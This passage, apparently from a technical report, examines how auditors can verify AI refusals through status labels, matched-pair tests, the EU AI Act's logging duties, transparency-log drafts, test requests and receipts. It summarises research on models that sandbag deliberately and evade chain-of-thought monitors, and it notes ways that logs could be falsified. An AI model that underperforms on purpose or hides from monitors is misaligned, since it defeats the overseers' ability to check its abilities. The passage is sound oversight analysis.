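A label from any of these providers is good evidence that the customer who received it did not get the output, except for any part that had already streamed. A label that names a filter also supports the claim that the system chose to withhold the output, and a category gives some idea of the rule. But nothing in the response prevents a provider from putting the same label on a crash.

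### When no record arrives

Sometimes the auditor has no label to read, such as when an AI agent in a group chat says nothing. A classic result in distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages, shows that there are limits to what anyone can learn from this silence.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that when messages between computers may take any length of time to arrive, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the computers reach agreement if even one of them may crash. The difficulty is that a crashed computer looks exactly like a slow one. Suppose an auditor declares an agent dead after 60 seconds of silence. The agent might have crashed, or it might be working normally and its message might arrive after 61 seconds. The auditor observes the same thing in both cases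 during the first 60 seconds, so no analysis of those observations can distinguish them. A longer wait has the same flaw, because the message might take longer still.

If there is a known limit on delay, an auditor can rule out a slow agent. For example, if an agent always finishes within 30 seconds and a message takes at most one second each way, the auditor can do so after 33 seconds of silence. The agent may have chosen not to answer, or it may not have been running, so the auditor still needs evidence that it was running.

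Heartbeats provide some of that evidence. These are short messages that a program sends at regular intervals, say every ten seconds, to show that it is still running. If heartbeats keep arriving while the agent says nothing, the program that sends them has not crashed. Missing heartbeats are weaker evidence, because they may only be late or lost. If the network loses 1% of messages independently, the chance of losing three particular heartbeats in a row is one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when a broken connection loses all three together. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out how much a group of computers can still achieve when its crash detectors mistake running computers for crashed ones.

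Heartbeats can also continue after the model has frozen if a separate program sends them. And an agent can be running without having seen the message it supposedly chose to ignore. A more useful heartbeat would include the number of the last message the agent handled and the outcome, such as "message 212 read, no reply sent". If true, this would rule out both a crash and an unread message, but an auditor would still be relying on the provider's word.

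### A test for "chose"

Even a true record that a filter blocked a request does not show that the forbidden content caused the block. The filter might block one request in three at random, or block every long request. A system chose not to answer, in a sense that an auditor can test, only if the outcome changes when the trigger (the feature of the request that the provider's rule names) changes and the system's ability to answer stays the same. This follows the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003), in which a cause is something one could change to change the effect.

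Suppose a provider says that its filter blocks requests for the home addresses of private individuals. An auditor can test this by writing a short fictional directory and asking the system to copy out one address. This is a better test than asking for a real person's address, which the model may not know. One version of the directory lists the address as a private individual's home, and the other lists the same address as a business. The task, the length and the correct answer are the same in both versions, so the system should be able to complete both.

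The auditor makes 100 such pairs and sends all 200 requests in random order, so that a busy hour or a server fault is equally likely to affect either version. A program records only the status code and the reason field, and deletes the replies unread. Each request needs a new conversation, because Anthropic warns that continuing after a refusal without resetting the context leads to more refusals. The auditor should turn off automatic fallback, and must send few enough forbidden requests to avoid penalties. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI stops its access to GPT-5, usually after seven days, and the harmless versions would then fail too.

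Suppose the system blocks 62 of the 100 private versions and 9 of the 100 business versions (invented figures, to show the calculation). The difference is 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53. If the trigger made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 71 out of 200, or 0.355, and the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.355 × 0.645 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.068

The difference is 0.53 / 0.068 ≈ 7.8 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a difference larger than about two standard errors only one time in twenty, and a difference of nearly eight almost never. A 95% confidence interval puts the effect of the trigger between 42 and 64 percentage points. With the business versions, the system could complete the task, or at least returned something without a block, 91 times out of 100.

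If the system had blocked 55 business versions and the same 62 private versions, the block rates would differ by 0.07, only one standard error from zero. The auditor would have 117 refusal labels but no good evidence that the rule had caused any of them.

This comparison treats the two groups as independent, but the requests in each pair share a directory. McNemar's test accounts for the pairing by using only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If the filter blocked only the private version in 55 pairs and only the business version in 2, the test statistic is (55 − 2) / √57 ≈ 7.0, which leads to the same conclusion.

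Researchers already use contrasting prompts to study refusals, but they read the replies. *XSTest* (2024), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, compares 250 safe prompts, some of which use alarming words such as "kill" in a harmless sense, with 200 unsafe ones. It classes each reply as a full answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal. A test based only on status codes can't identify partial refusals, and it misses any refusal that the provider delivers as ordinary text. In the invented example, the filter did not block 38 private versions, but the model may have refused some of those in its own words, so the system gave out an address in at most 38% of cases.

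A positive result shows that a rule is operating, but not why the provider added it. The figures would be the same if the filter matched keywords, if it assessed the privacy of the person concerned, or if the provider had added the rule to avoid a lawsuit. More pairs can narrow down what the rule is. If the filter also blocks the address of a "private beach", it is probably reacting to a word. But more pairs can't explain the provider's reason. Anthropic's "frontier_llm" category, for example, covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. These refusals have the same "refusal" label as those for biological weapons, and only the category indicates that the reason is commercial.

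The test, like the companies' rerun in the Dutch case, is direct evidence only about the requests it includes. A provider that recognises the auditor's requests could also apply the rule only to those requests.

### Refusal or inability?

Instead of openly blocking a request, a model can also withhold an answer by deliberately giving a bad one. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. It leaves a normal status code because, as far as the software can tell, the model has completed its reply.

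Some partial answers are intentional and honest. OpenAI says it trained earlier versions of ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse, and that with GPT-5 it moved away from this approach for requests that could serve good or bad purposes. A model might explain how public registers work but leave out the address. The matched-pair test would count this as an answer.

Sandbagging is harder to identify because the model appears unable to do the task. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and retested it. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but it can raise the score of a model that is holding back, presumably because it disrupts the underperformance more than the ability. The method requires access to the weights, which outside auditors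 seldom have, and a person or program has to mark the answers.

Another approach is to read the model's reasoning. Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025), in *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, told models to underperform while a monitor read their reasoning. When the models did underperform, they escaped detection 16% to 36% of the time. This approach also requires access to the reasoning, which an auditor of withheld outputs may not have.

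In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team try to identify those models, which it could not do reliably. Methods that relied only on outward behaviour failed when sandbagging models imitated a weaker model. Further training worked best at recovering the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance. But training sometimes improved honest models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

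Each of these methods needs the model's outputs, reasoning or internals, so none works from status codes alone. The researchers also measured deliberate underperformance on tests, not refusals to users. But a person doesn't always have to read the outputs. In the directory test, the auditor already knows the correct address, so a program can compare it with the reply and report only "match" or "no match". If the system copies the business address correctly and gets the private one wrong, inability is an unlikely explanation. The auditor has to write the answer in advance, so this comparison wouldn't work for a dangerous procedure that nobody should write down.

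### What the law requires providers to log

The EU's AI Act is the most obvious legal source of such records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on sale, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations that use their systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

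Article 12's logging duty covers only high-risk systems, which include AI that sorts job applications, assesses creditworthiness or acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. A general chatbot or image generator is not high-risk merely because it can produce illegal content, so Article 12 would not normally have required xAI to log Grok's refusals. The duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

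Article 12 does not mention refusals. If a recruitment system declined to score an applicant, its provider could reasonably treat this as an event relevant to monitoring and log it, but the article does not explicitly require a recorded outcome for every request. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the people who verified the result, and the input data for which the search led to a match. If a search finds no match, the law requires a record that it took place, but not the image that the system checked.

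## How does a tamper-evident log record a refusal?

A provider that keeps its own logs can also edit them. Even a provider legally required to keep records for six months could delete an embarrassing entry before an inspection, and the inspector might not notice. A transparency log makes such tampering detectable. Its operator only adds entries at the end, and outsiders can use a few hashes to check that earlier entries have not been removed or changed. The latest version of Kamimura's draft (version 04, dated 24 October 2026) describes how a provider could record refusals in such a log.

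### How the log works

The best-known transparency logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for detecting wrongly issued website certificates. Browsers trust organisations called certificate authorities to certify that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. If an authority certifies the wrong key, a criminal can impersonate a bank. Authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request.

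In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, extended the idea to other kinds of signed statement. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) describes the general design, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks the signature, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt.

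Suppose a log holds eight entries, A to H. As in CoIn, the operator combines their hashes in pairs to build a hash tree. Eight hashes become four (AB, CD, EF and GH), then two (ABCD and EFGH), then one, the root. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a signed head. Anyone who keeps a copy of this head has a commitment to all eight entries and their order.

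A receipt proves that a particular entry is in the log. For entry H, the operator supplies three hashes: those for G, EF and ABCD. The holder of the receipt hashes H, then combines the result with G to get GH, with EF to get EFGH, and with ABCD to get the root. If this root matches the one the operator signed, H is in the log. Birkholz and colleagues give an example receipt with this structure, for the last of eight entries. The number of hashes grows slowly with the size of the log, so a receipt from a log of a million entries needs only about 20. The holder can check a receipt without contacting the service. The service must add the statement to its log before releasing the receipt, rather than promise to add it later.

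A consistency check shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier head. Suppose an auditor kept the head from when the log held only A to D. The root in that head is the hash for ABCD. The operator now supplies the hash for EFGH, and the auditor combines the two. The result should equal the root in the current head. If the operator had altered or deleted B in the meantime, the current root would depend on a different hash for ABCD, and the check would fail. (It takes a few more hashes when the size of the old log is not a power of two.)

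A break in the log's history is legitimate only if someone has stolen the service's signing key. In that case, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll the log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. The rollback removes all entries after that point, and their receipts no longer prove much because the thief could have signed them. An auditor who finds a rollback should ask for good evidence of the theft.

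### When the operator shows two histories

An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, which is called equivocation. For example, entry F could be a refusal in the version a regulator sees and a delivered image in the version a journalist sees. Each version has its own root, valid receipts and a consistent history, so neither reader would find anything wrong by checking only their own version.

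The regulator and the journalist can expose it by comparing signed heads. Both heads cover eight entries, but the roots differ. An honest operator never signs two different roots for the same number of entries, so the two signatures are proof of misconduct that anyone can check. If one reader has a head for eight entries and the other has a head for ten, they can ask the operator for a consistency check, and the operator won't be able to supply a valid one.

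This only helps if the readers compare heads. Birkholz and colleagues do not specify how the participants notify each other of changes. Kamimura lists three precautions: auditors can exchange heads (known as gossip), the provider can register its records with several services, or someone can anchor the records in a public ledger.

Gossip suits certificate logs because they are public. A refusal log would probably have far fewer readers, since the draft recommends access controls because request times reveal users' habits and session numbers link one request to another. If a regulator were the only reader, it would have nobody to compare heads with. The operator could still publish the heads, which contain no entries, and restrict access to everything else. This would reveal roughly how many requests the provider handles.

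### What goes into the record

Under Kamimura's scheme, each request produces two records. The system creates an ATTEMPT record when it receives the request, before any safety check begins. It then creates exactly one outcome record: DENY if it refuses, GENERATE if it produces the content, or ERROR if it fails. The provider signs both records and should register them with a transparency service. Every record has a type, an identifier, a time and the name of the system that issued it, and the other fields depend on the type.

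| Record | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | Hash of the prompt; type of input, such as text or image | Hashes of attached files; session; hash of the user's identity; model; content policy |
| DENY | Identifier of the attempt | Risk category; score from 0 to 1; reason in words; whether a human reviewer took part |
| GENERATE | Identifier of the attempt | Hash of the output |
| ERROR | Identifier of the attempt | Error code; error message |

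In the draft's example, an image generator receives a request that contains text and a picture. One second later it records a DENY in the category "NCII_RISK", for non-consensual intimate images, with a score of 0.94. This would help an auditor, but the category and score are optional. A provider could omit them, along with the name of the policy, and still comply. The auditor would then have the provider's claim that it refused something at a certain time, but wouldn't know which rule it applied.

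The separate ERROR record improves on the status codes that group faults with refusals, but a provider can still record a crash as a DENY. The draft also has no outcome for a partial answer. If a filter cuts off an address after the street name, the provider would have to record the result as either a refusal or a successful generation, and neither would be fully accurate.

DENY has no field for a hash of the content, which is the most important omission for withheld outputs. If an output filter discards a finished image, the record can be identical to one for a request that an input filter stopped before the model ran, so it can't show that the system generated anything. Providers can add their own fields and could include a commitment to the discarded image, but the draft does not define such a field or explain how an auditor should interpret it. GENERATE has a field for an output hash,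 which is meant to help trace delivered content.

The draft forbids storing the original prompt, to keep the log from becoming a collection of harmful requests, but anyone who already has a prompt can search for its hash. With a log like this, Offlimits could have given the Amsterdam court the prompt behind its video, and the court could have looked for an ATTEMPT with the same hash on 9 March. A matching GENERATE would have been a signed admission by X and xAI that Grok had produced something in reply. A failed search would have been much weaker evidence, since one extra space changes the hash and the draft does not specify which text counts as the prompt.

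Hashing also hides a prompt only from people who can't guess it. The prompt hash in the draft's example begins with the same digits as the SHA-256 hash of "Hello World!".

### What an auditor can check

The draft uses the term "Verifiable Refusal Record" for an ATTEMPT and a DENY with their receipts. To check one, an auditor confirms that both receipts are valid for the transparency service and that both records carry the provider's valid signature. The auditor then confirms that the DENY refers to the ATTEMPT's identifier and that its timestamp is no earlier than the ATTEMPT's. None of these checks requires the prompt or the withheld output.

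If all four checks succeed, the provider signed a claim that it refused this request, and the log has preserved it. Like any signed statement, the claim may still be false, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that registration in a SCITT log doesn't change this.

The auditor also can't confirm that the system created the ATTEMPT before the safety check. Much of the scheme depends on that order, which is meant to stop a provider from waiting for the filter's decision and then logging only the requests that make it look good. But the provider writes the times in both records, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order of entries in a log need not match the order in which issuers signed them. The service's registration times are harder to falsify, but they show the order of events only if the provider registers records as it creates them.

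Kamimura suggests daily registration for voluntary use, registration within minutes for providers with legal logging duties, and registration within seconds for the highest assurance. With daily registration, a provider could wait until midnight, drop the requests it didn't want recorded, backdate the remaining attempts, and still pass every check. It would be much better evidence if the provider obtained a receipt for the ATTEMPT before running the filter, but the draft does not require this.

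### How a false count can balance

The draft's main safeguard is the completeness rule, under which every registered ATTEMPT must have exactly one outcome. In numbers,

attempts = generated + denied + errors

Suppose a provider handles 1,000 requests, delivers 940 images, refuses 50 requests and has 10 errors. The log then holds 2,000 records, and the count balances:

1,000 = 940 + 50 + 10

If the provider deletes the records of 20 delivered images but leaves their attempts, the number of recorded outcomes falls to 980 and the auditor sees 20 attempts without an outcome. The auditor must also match each attempt to its outcome, because the totals can agree even when individual records are wrong. If one attempt has both a GENERATE and a DENY and another has no outcome, the number of outcomes is still 1,000.

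An attempt without an outcome may also be harmless, because the system may still be working on the request or a human may be reviewing it. Under the draft, providers should document how long such delays usually last, but there is no time limit, so an auditor needs a cut-off date after which a missing outcome counts as a violation.

A more careful provider would remove the 20 delivered images together with their attempts. The count still balances:

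980 = 920 + 50 + 10

It could also leave every attempt in place and record a delivered image as a refusal:

1,000 = 939 + 51 + 10

The completeness rule can't detect either change. The log's own commitment can, but only if the provider makes the change after registering the original records.

| What the provider does | Before registration | After registration |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 20 delivered images and their attempts | The log holds 1,960 records from the start, and no check fails | A log of 1,960 records can't match an earlier head for 2,000 |
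| Records a delivered image as a refusal | The log preserves the false DENY, and no check fails | An altered record changes the root; an added DENY gives the attempt two outcomes |

Kamimura concedes that the rule still holds if someone deletes both an attempt and its outcome. He says that detecting the deletion requires a commitment to the whole set of records, either through the transparency service's log or through a batch that the provider has anchored elsewhere along with its event count.

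Deleting registered records would also require the service's help, and the draft offers no protection if the provider and the service collude. An auditor who had kept the head for 2,000 records would still catch this deletion. But the draft doesn't require the service to be independent of the provider, so an auditor should find out who runs the service before relying on the log.

A provider can also hide registered records without changing the log. The draft describes an "evidence pack", a bundle of records, receipts and public keys for a regulator or auditor. The provider could leave 40 of its 2,000 records out of the pack. Every receipt in it would be valid, and the count would still balance. To find the gap, the auditor must get the complete list of the provider's records from the transparency service and compare it with the pack. The log size in the signed head is not enough if the service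 also registers other companies' statements.

Even an honest and complete log can't establish how well the filter works. The log in the example records 50 refusals among 1,000 requests. Suppose all 50 refused requests were forbidden. The filter stopped 91% of forbidden requests if there were 55 in total, but only 10% if there were 500. The log would look the same in both cases, because an ATTEMPT has no risk category and a harmful image that got past the filter appears as an ordinary GENERATE. The auditor would also need a separate estimate of how many requests were forbidden.

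Certificate Transparency also has a means of enforcement that a refusal log lacks. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can choose to register only some of their statements, and advise recipients not to accept any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A browser can reject an unlogged certificate, which makes the certificate useless. A user who receives an unlogged image can view and share it as easily as a logged one. The provider therefore has no comparable need to log it, and the draft provides no way to detect a request that the provider never logged.

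### Who supports the draft

Kamimura accepts that a record shows only a claimed refusal and its time, and that it does not prove no unlogged generation occurred. He knows of no implementation outside his own organisation, the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which has published a proof of concept. Nobody has assessed that proof of concept against the records that his draft defines. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted an evidence pack containing these records in any proceeding.

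The draft is a single-author Internet-Draft with no formal standing as a standard. The IETF has not endorsed it, no working group has adopted it, and it will expire on 27 April 2027 unless the author replaces it. The SCITT architecture it builds on does have the consensus of the IETF community, but that consensus covers the general design of the log, not its use for refusals. Birkholz and colleagues limit their examples to the software supply chain, though they say the design suits other supply chains too.

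There is little public reaction to report. Of the 3,531 messages in the IETF's SCITT working group mailing list archive in mid-October 2026, the newest 40, sent between 22 September and 14 October, include a call to adopt a different draft, on a format for receipts, but none has a subject line that mentions refusals. Earlier messages may well discuss the draft, since Kamimura thanks the group for feedback, particularly on whether the work falls within its remit. In an earlier set of revision notes, Kamimura addresses that question by explaining that the draft defines what the records mean and leaves their encoding to each provider.

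A proposed working group on auditing AI agents could cover some of the same ground. Mirja Kuehlewind and Henk Birkholz, who is listed first on the SCITT architecture, circulated a charter for it on the list, in a thread that includes a reply by Brooks (2026), *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. The group would define common records of what users ask for, what agents do and who authorised them, but the charter doesn't mention refusals. *Refusal Transparency*, a draft posted at the IETF (2026) in July, covers refusals of actions by AI agents rather than refusals of requests for content.

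The author has an interest in the scheme's success. The draft directs readers to a companion specification that defines the evidence pack in detail, CAP-SRP ("Content/Creative AI Profile – Safe Refusal Provenance"), which VeritasChain publishes. A related VeritasChain draft on a different logging standard, posted at the IETF (2026) in January, refers to a certification policy, so the organisation may hope to certify companies that use its standards. This doesn't make the technical claims wrong, but an auditor should give more weight to the limits the author concedes than to his account of why the scheme is needed.

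Kamimura's claims have become more modest over time. He originally called a logged refusal a "Negative Proof", then renamed it a "Verifiable Refusal Record" in the next revision. In that revision, posted within weeks of the Grok incident, Kamimura (2026) presented the scheme as addressing Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. In the October version, he warns that following its advice does not by itself establish compliance with any regulation. In August, he still wrote that creating the ATTEMPT before the safety check "prevents" selective logging. He now says that it makes selective logging detectable among registered attempts.

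The wording on special hardware also changed. In August, Kamimura wrote that "complete prevention" of omitted records would require outside mechanisms such as trusted execution, in which protected hardware provides evidence of which code it is running. The October version still mentions these mechanisms but adds that they don't by themselves establish that the provider logged every request.

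## Can an auditor detect requests that were never logged?

A valid refusal record covers only one request. To verify that the content never reached the user, an auditor would have to account for everything the system did. A provider could refuse a request for an image at 14:03, log the refusal, and deliver the same image at 14:04 in response to a second, unlogged request. An auditor who checked the 14:03 record would find nothing wrong with it.

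### Refused once, answered the next time

This can happen without any dishonesty, because language models select tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies.

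Unlike most evidence on withheld outputs, these figures come from actual refusals. They probably overstate the instability somewhat, because the labelling model also made mistakes. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of prompts were labelled differently from one seed to another. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences in the processors and partly to inconsistent labelling. The models were small and had no external filters, so the rates for a commercial service could be quite different.

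One of the prompts asked for a copyrighted passage. The model refused 10 times, answered partly 7 times and answered fully 3 times. If every new attempt had a 3 in 20 chance of a full answer, a user who tried ten times would get the passage with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The provider could then show an auditor a true record of a refusal even though the user had the text.

The user could also try another channel. A provider may offer the same model through an app, a website, an API and a social network, each with its own filters. The companies' rerun in the Dutch case covered only Grok's function inside X. If every channel writes to the same log, an auditor can search it for other attempts with the same prompt hash, but a reworded prompt will have a different hash. If a channel doesn't write to the log, the auditor has no record of attempts made there, and the completeness rule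 doesn't help because it applies only to attempts the provider has registered.

### Sending test requests

An auditor can't list other people's requests, but it knows its own. It can send *k* requests that look like ordinary traffic, record the text, time and outcome of each, and later check that every one appears in the log with the outcome it saw.

Suppose the provider leaves a share *f* of all requests out of the log, chosen at random. Each test then has a probability of 1 − *f* of being in the log, and the chance that all *k* are there is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of catching at least one omission is therefore

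1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If the provider drops 1% of requests from the log, 300 tests have about a 95% chance of catching it. If it drops 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests for the same chance.

Customers of online storage companies can use the same calculation to check that a company still has their files. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese and colleagues describe a customer who has stored a file of a million blocks and asks for proof that the company still has 460 of them, picked at random. If the company has lost or damaged 1% of the blocks, the customer has an over 99% chance of finding out. But if only one block is missing, the customer would have to check 950,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding out.

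The storage customer also has two advantages that an auditor of refusals lacks. The storage company must decide which blocks to keep before it knows which ones the customer will pick, whereas an AI provider sees each request and its own reply before deciding whether to log them. And the customer can sample from the whole file, while the auditor can sample only from requests it has sent itself.

If all *n* tests appear in the log, the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for *f*, the fraction of requests the provider fails to log, at about 3/*n*. The rule comes from setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *f*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the provider drops less than 1% of requests like the tests. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 unlogged requests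 a day at a service that receives ten million.

Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, warns that finding no cases does not show that the drug never causes the effect, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. An auditor should likewise ask how wide a range of requests it sent.

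An auditor should also interpret a missing test carefully, since late registration or a mismatched prompt hash could explain it. If the auditor reports receiving an image for a request logged as refused, the provider can claim the image came from somewhere else. The auditor should therefore record the account, exact prompt and date of every test, and ideally have a witness.

### What the tests can't catch

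The formula holds only if the provider treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. A provider might recognise them by the account, payment card, network address or repetitive wording, and log them all. If it recognises 90% of 300 tests, only the other 30 can expose a missing log entry, and the chance of catching a provider that drops 1% of requests falls from 95% to 26%. If it recognises all of them, the chance is zero however many the auditor sends.

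Certificate Transparency has the same weakness. According to its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google runs random compliance tests on the logs that Chrome trusts. To monitor them, it asks log operators to accept certificates from a Google root, the Merge Delay Monitor Root. An operator could presumably recognise test certificates by that root and handle them more carefully than others. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*, makes the general point that submitting certificates and checking that they appear verifies a log only when there is no malice.

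A dishonest provider would also drop the requests that embarrass it, rather than a random selection. These are mostly requests where the filter failed and the system delivered something forbidden. The log could include all of an auditor's thousands of harmless tests and still omit every one of those deliveries. To catch this, the auditor's tests have to get past the filter and produce the kind of content the provider wants to hide.

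Sending test requests for the worst content may be a crime. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that roughly 0.8% of Grok's sexualised images appeared to depict children. If a provider had left exactly those images out of its log, a random sample of 300 from the full set would have a 90% chance of including at least one. But no auditor could draw that sample without access to the users' own requests. Lawful tests would find nothing even if *f*, the share of requests missing from the log, were 100% for this category.

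An auditor can come closer to testing the forbidden requests by sending lawful ones that resemble them, such as requests to undress adults who have agreed to the use of their photographs. If the provider delivers these images without logging them, the auditor will find out. If the provider logs them all, the auditor still learns little about images of children, because the provider may use a separate filter and rule for them.

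### The Refusal Digest

Another approach is to test a system that has no other traffic, so that the auditor can examine its entire record. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026; Internet-Draft, latest revision 02, 21 July 2026) proposes this for software that controls what AI agents may do, including who may take over an authority or change a rule. Under this proposal, the operator attacks a fresh, isolated copy of its own system and publishes the results as a signed file called a Refusal Digest.

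Suppose the attack tries to amend a rule without permission. If it succeeded, the system would add an event of the type "AmendmentRatified" to its ledger, the signed list of everything it has recorded. The digest lists this event type as forbidden and includes the system's exact error message and the complete ledger of the attempt. Because the copy is new and handles only this one attack, the ledger is short enough to publish in full. Anyone with the operator's public key can check the signature, recompute the hash of every event, and confirm that no forbidden event appears, all without contacting the operator.

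If the defence fails, the operator is supposed to record the result as an "unexpected_pass" and publish it anyway. A digest with this result still passes the signature check, so a reader must also compare the number of refusals with the number of attacks.

A dishonest operator could run the attacks once, get a good result, and publish the same ledger every month. The current format lets readers detect this with a seed, a 32-byte value in each digest. (Unlike the seeds in Larsen's experiment, it doesn't control a model's random choices.) The operator must calculate the identifiers used in each test, and the order of some steps, from this seed, and a reader can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the ledger. An old ledger contains identifiers from an old seed, so it won't match a digest with a new one. Operators can also derive each seed from the hash of the previous digest,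 which links the runs into a chain. The attacks themselves stay the same so that readers know what the operator tested.

Sabey lets the operator choose the seed and argues that the operator gains nothing by choosing carefully, since the system must refuse every attack whatever the seed. That is reasonable for a fixed software rule, but not for a language model that refuses only most of the time. If a model refuses each of 20 attacks with 95% probability, it will refuse all of them in about 36% of runs. An operator who repeats the test and publishes only the clean run would need about three attempts on average.

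The draft states its two main limits. First, the operator tests itself, and its signature does not show who ran the attacks. Second, the digest does not tie the test to the software version that customers use, so an operator could test a strict version and deploy a lax one. Sabey suggests that later versions of the draft could add an independent tester's signature and a fingerprint of the deployed software. A digest also doesn't cover attacks outside its list or anything that happens between runs.

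A further problem with using the method for withheld content is that an image exists whether or not the software records it. Where a change takes effect by being recorded, as in a register of who holds which authority, a missing event is good evidence that nothing changed. But a fresh copy of an image generator could produce a forbidden picture, write nothing to its ledger, and leave the same evidence that the digest treats as a refusal.

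Sabey reports that the format comes from a production system whose operator runs the attacks on a schedule. This is the developer's own account, and it concerns records of authority, not requests for content.

### Receipts in users' hands

Real requests make better tests than imitation ones, because they don't come from an auditor whom the provider could recognise. Chrome checks certificate logs this way. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually 24 hours. The website then sends visitors the promise along with its certificate. Some Chrome users have agreed to share the promises their browsers receive, and Google checks whether the logs added the certificates. A signed promise with no matching entry is evidence against the log, and the log's operator can't easily explain it away.

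In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) used automated proof software to work out whom each version of the system could correctly blame for an attack. They found that basic Certificate Transparency works only if the log is honest. Checking users' promises removed that assumption, but having readers compare signed heads did not, because an entry can be missing from every reader's version.

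The method has had some practical use. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) lists these user-supplied promises among the sources of the incidents that Chrome's engineers investigate. However, Treitz and Künnemann could confirm the method's use in only one of the browsers they examined, Chrome, which checks only a random selection of certificates.

An AI provider could give users a signed receipt for each request as it arrives, before the filter runs. Suppose that 1% of users, chosen at random, later submit their receipts to an auditor, who checks them against the log. If the provider had left 20 requests out of the log, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 500 missing requests, it would be over 99%.

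But the users who submit receipts would not be a random 1%. Someone who asked for an illegal image and got it has a strong reason not to submit a receipt, and those are the deliveries a provider would most like to hide. The provider could also not issue a receipt for a request it doesn't plan to log, and a user who wants an image will probably accept it without one.

Receipts also raise a privacy problem. Treitz and Künnemann note that none of the browsers they studied asks the log directly whether it contains a certificate, partly because asking would reveal which sites the user visits. A user's receipts would likewise reveal when they used the AI service, and if the receipts included prompt hashes, someone could test guesses at the prompts against them.

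### Records that both sides sign

Only the provider signs a receipt. In *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July, both parties sign. The draft is for AI agents from different organisations that deal with each other, such as one company's purchasing agent ordering from another's sales agent.

The exchange has four steps. The requesting organisation signs its request, which includes a hash of the content, a time, and a random number that prevents reuse of the request. The other organisation checks the request against fixed rules and then signs a statement of the outcome, such as executed, denied, timed out or failed. This statement refers to the request by its hash. Each side then signs an acknowledgment that it received the other's statement. Finally, both organisations should register the records with a transparency service.

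A refusal goes through the same four steps as a completed order. The organisation that refused can therefore show that the other side knew of the refusal, and the organisation that asked can show that its request arrived. Neither can later deny the exchange by editing its own log. The draft also allows only one outcome statement per request. Running a request again requires a new signed request, so a second run would leave a separate record if both sides followed the rules.

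Mih discusses cases where an organisation receives a refusal and never acknowledges it, or carries out an action and never signs the outcome. The other side can register what it has and mark the missing part as a timeout, which leaves evidence that the exchange was incomplete. If one party can't sign at all, the transaction may continue with a record marked as less reliable. Mih expects arrangements where only one party can sign to last for years, and warns that an attacker will prefer the less reliable record.

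Two signatures also don't help when both parties want to hide the exchange, as a user who asks for a forbidden image and a provider that delivers it might. The method is therefore best suited to business disputes, where at least one side benefits from keeping the evidence. It is also far from ready for use, because the first version of the draft leaves the format of all four signed objects to a later revision. Two companies that implemented it today might not be able to read each other's records.

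### Comparing the log with other totals

An auditor who can't get records of individual requests may still be able to compare the total in the refusal log with totals from other records. A request usually leaves traces outside the log. It passes through a gateway, the server that receives traffic and forwards it to the model. The provider may charge for it, and a processor has to run the model. If the log contains fewer requests than these other records imply, the provider has to explain the difference.

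| Total | What it should match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
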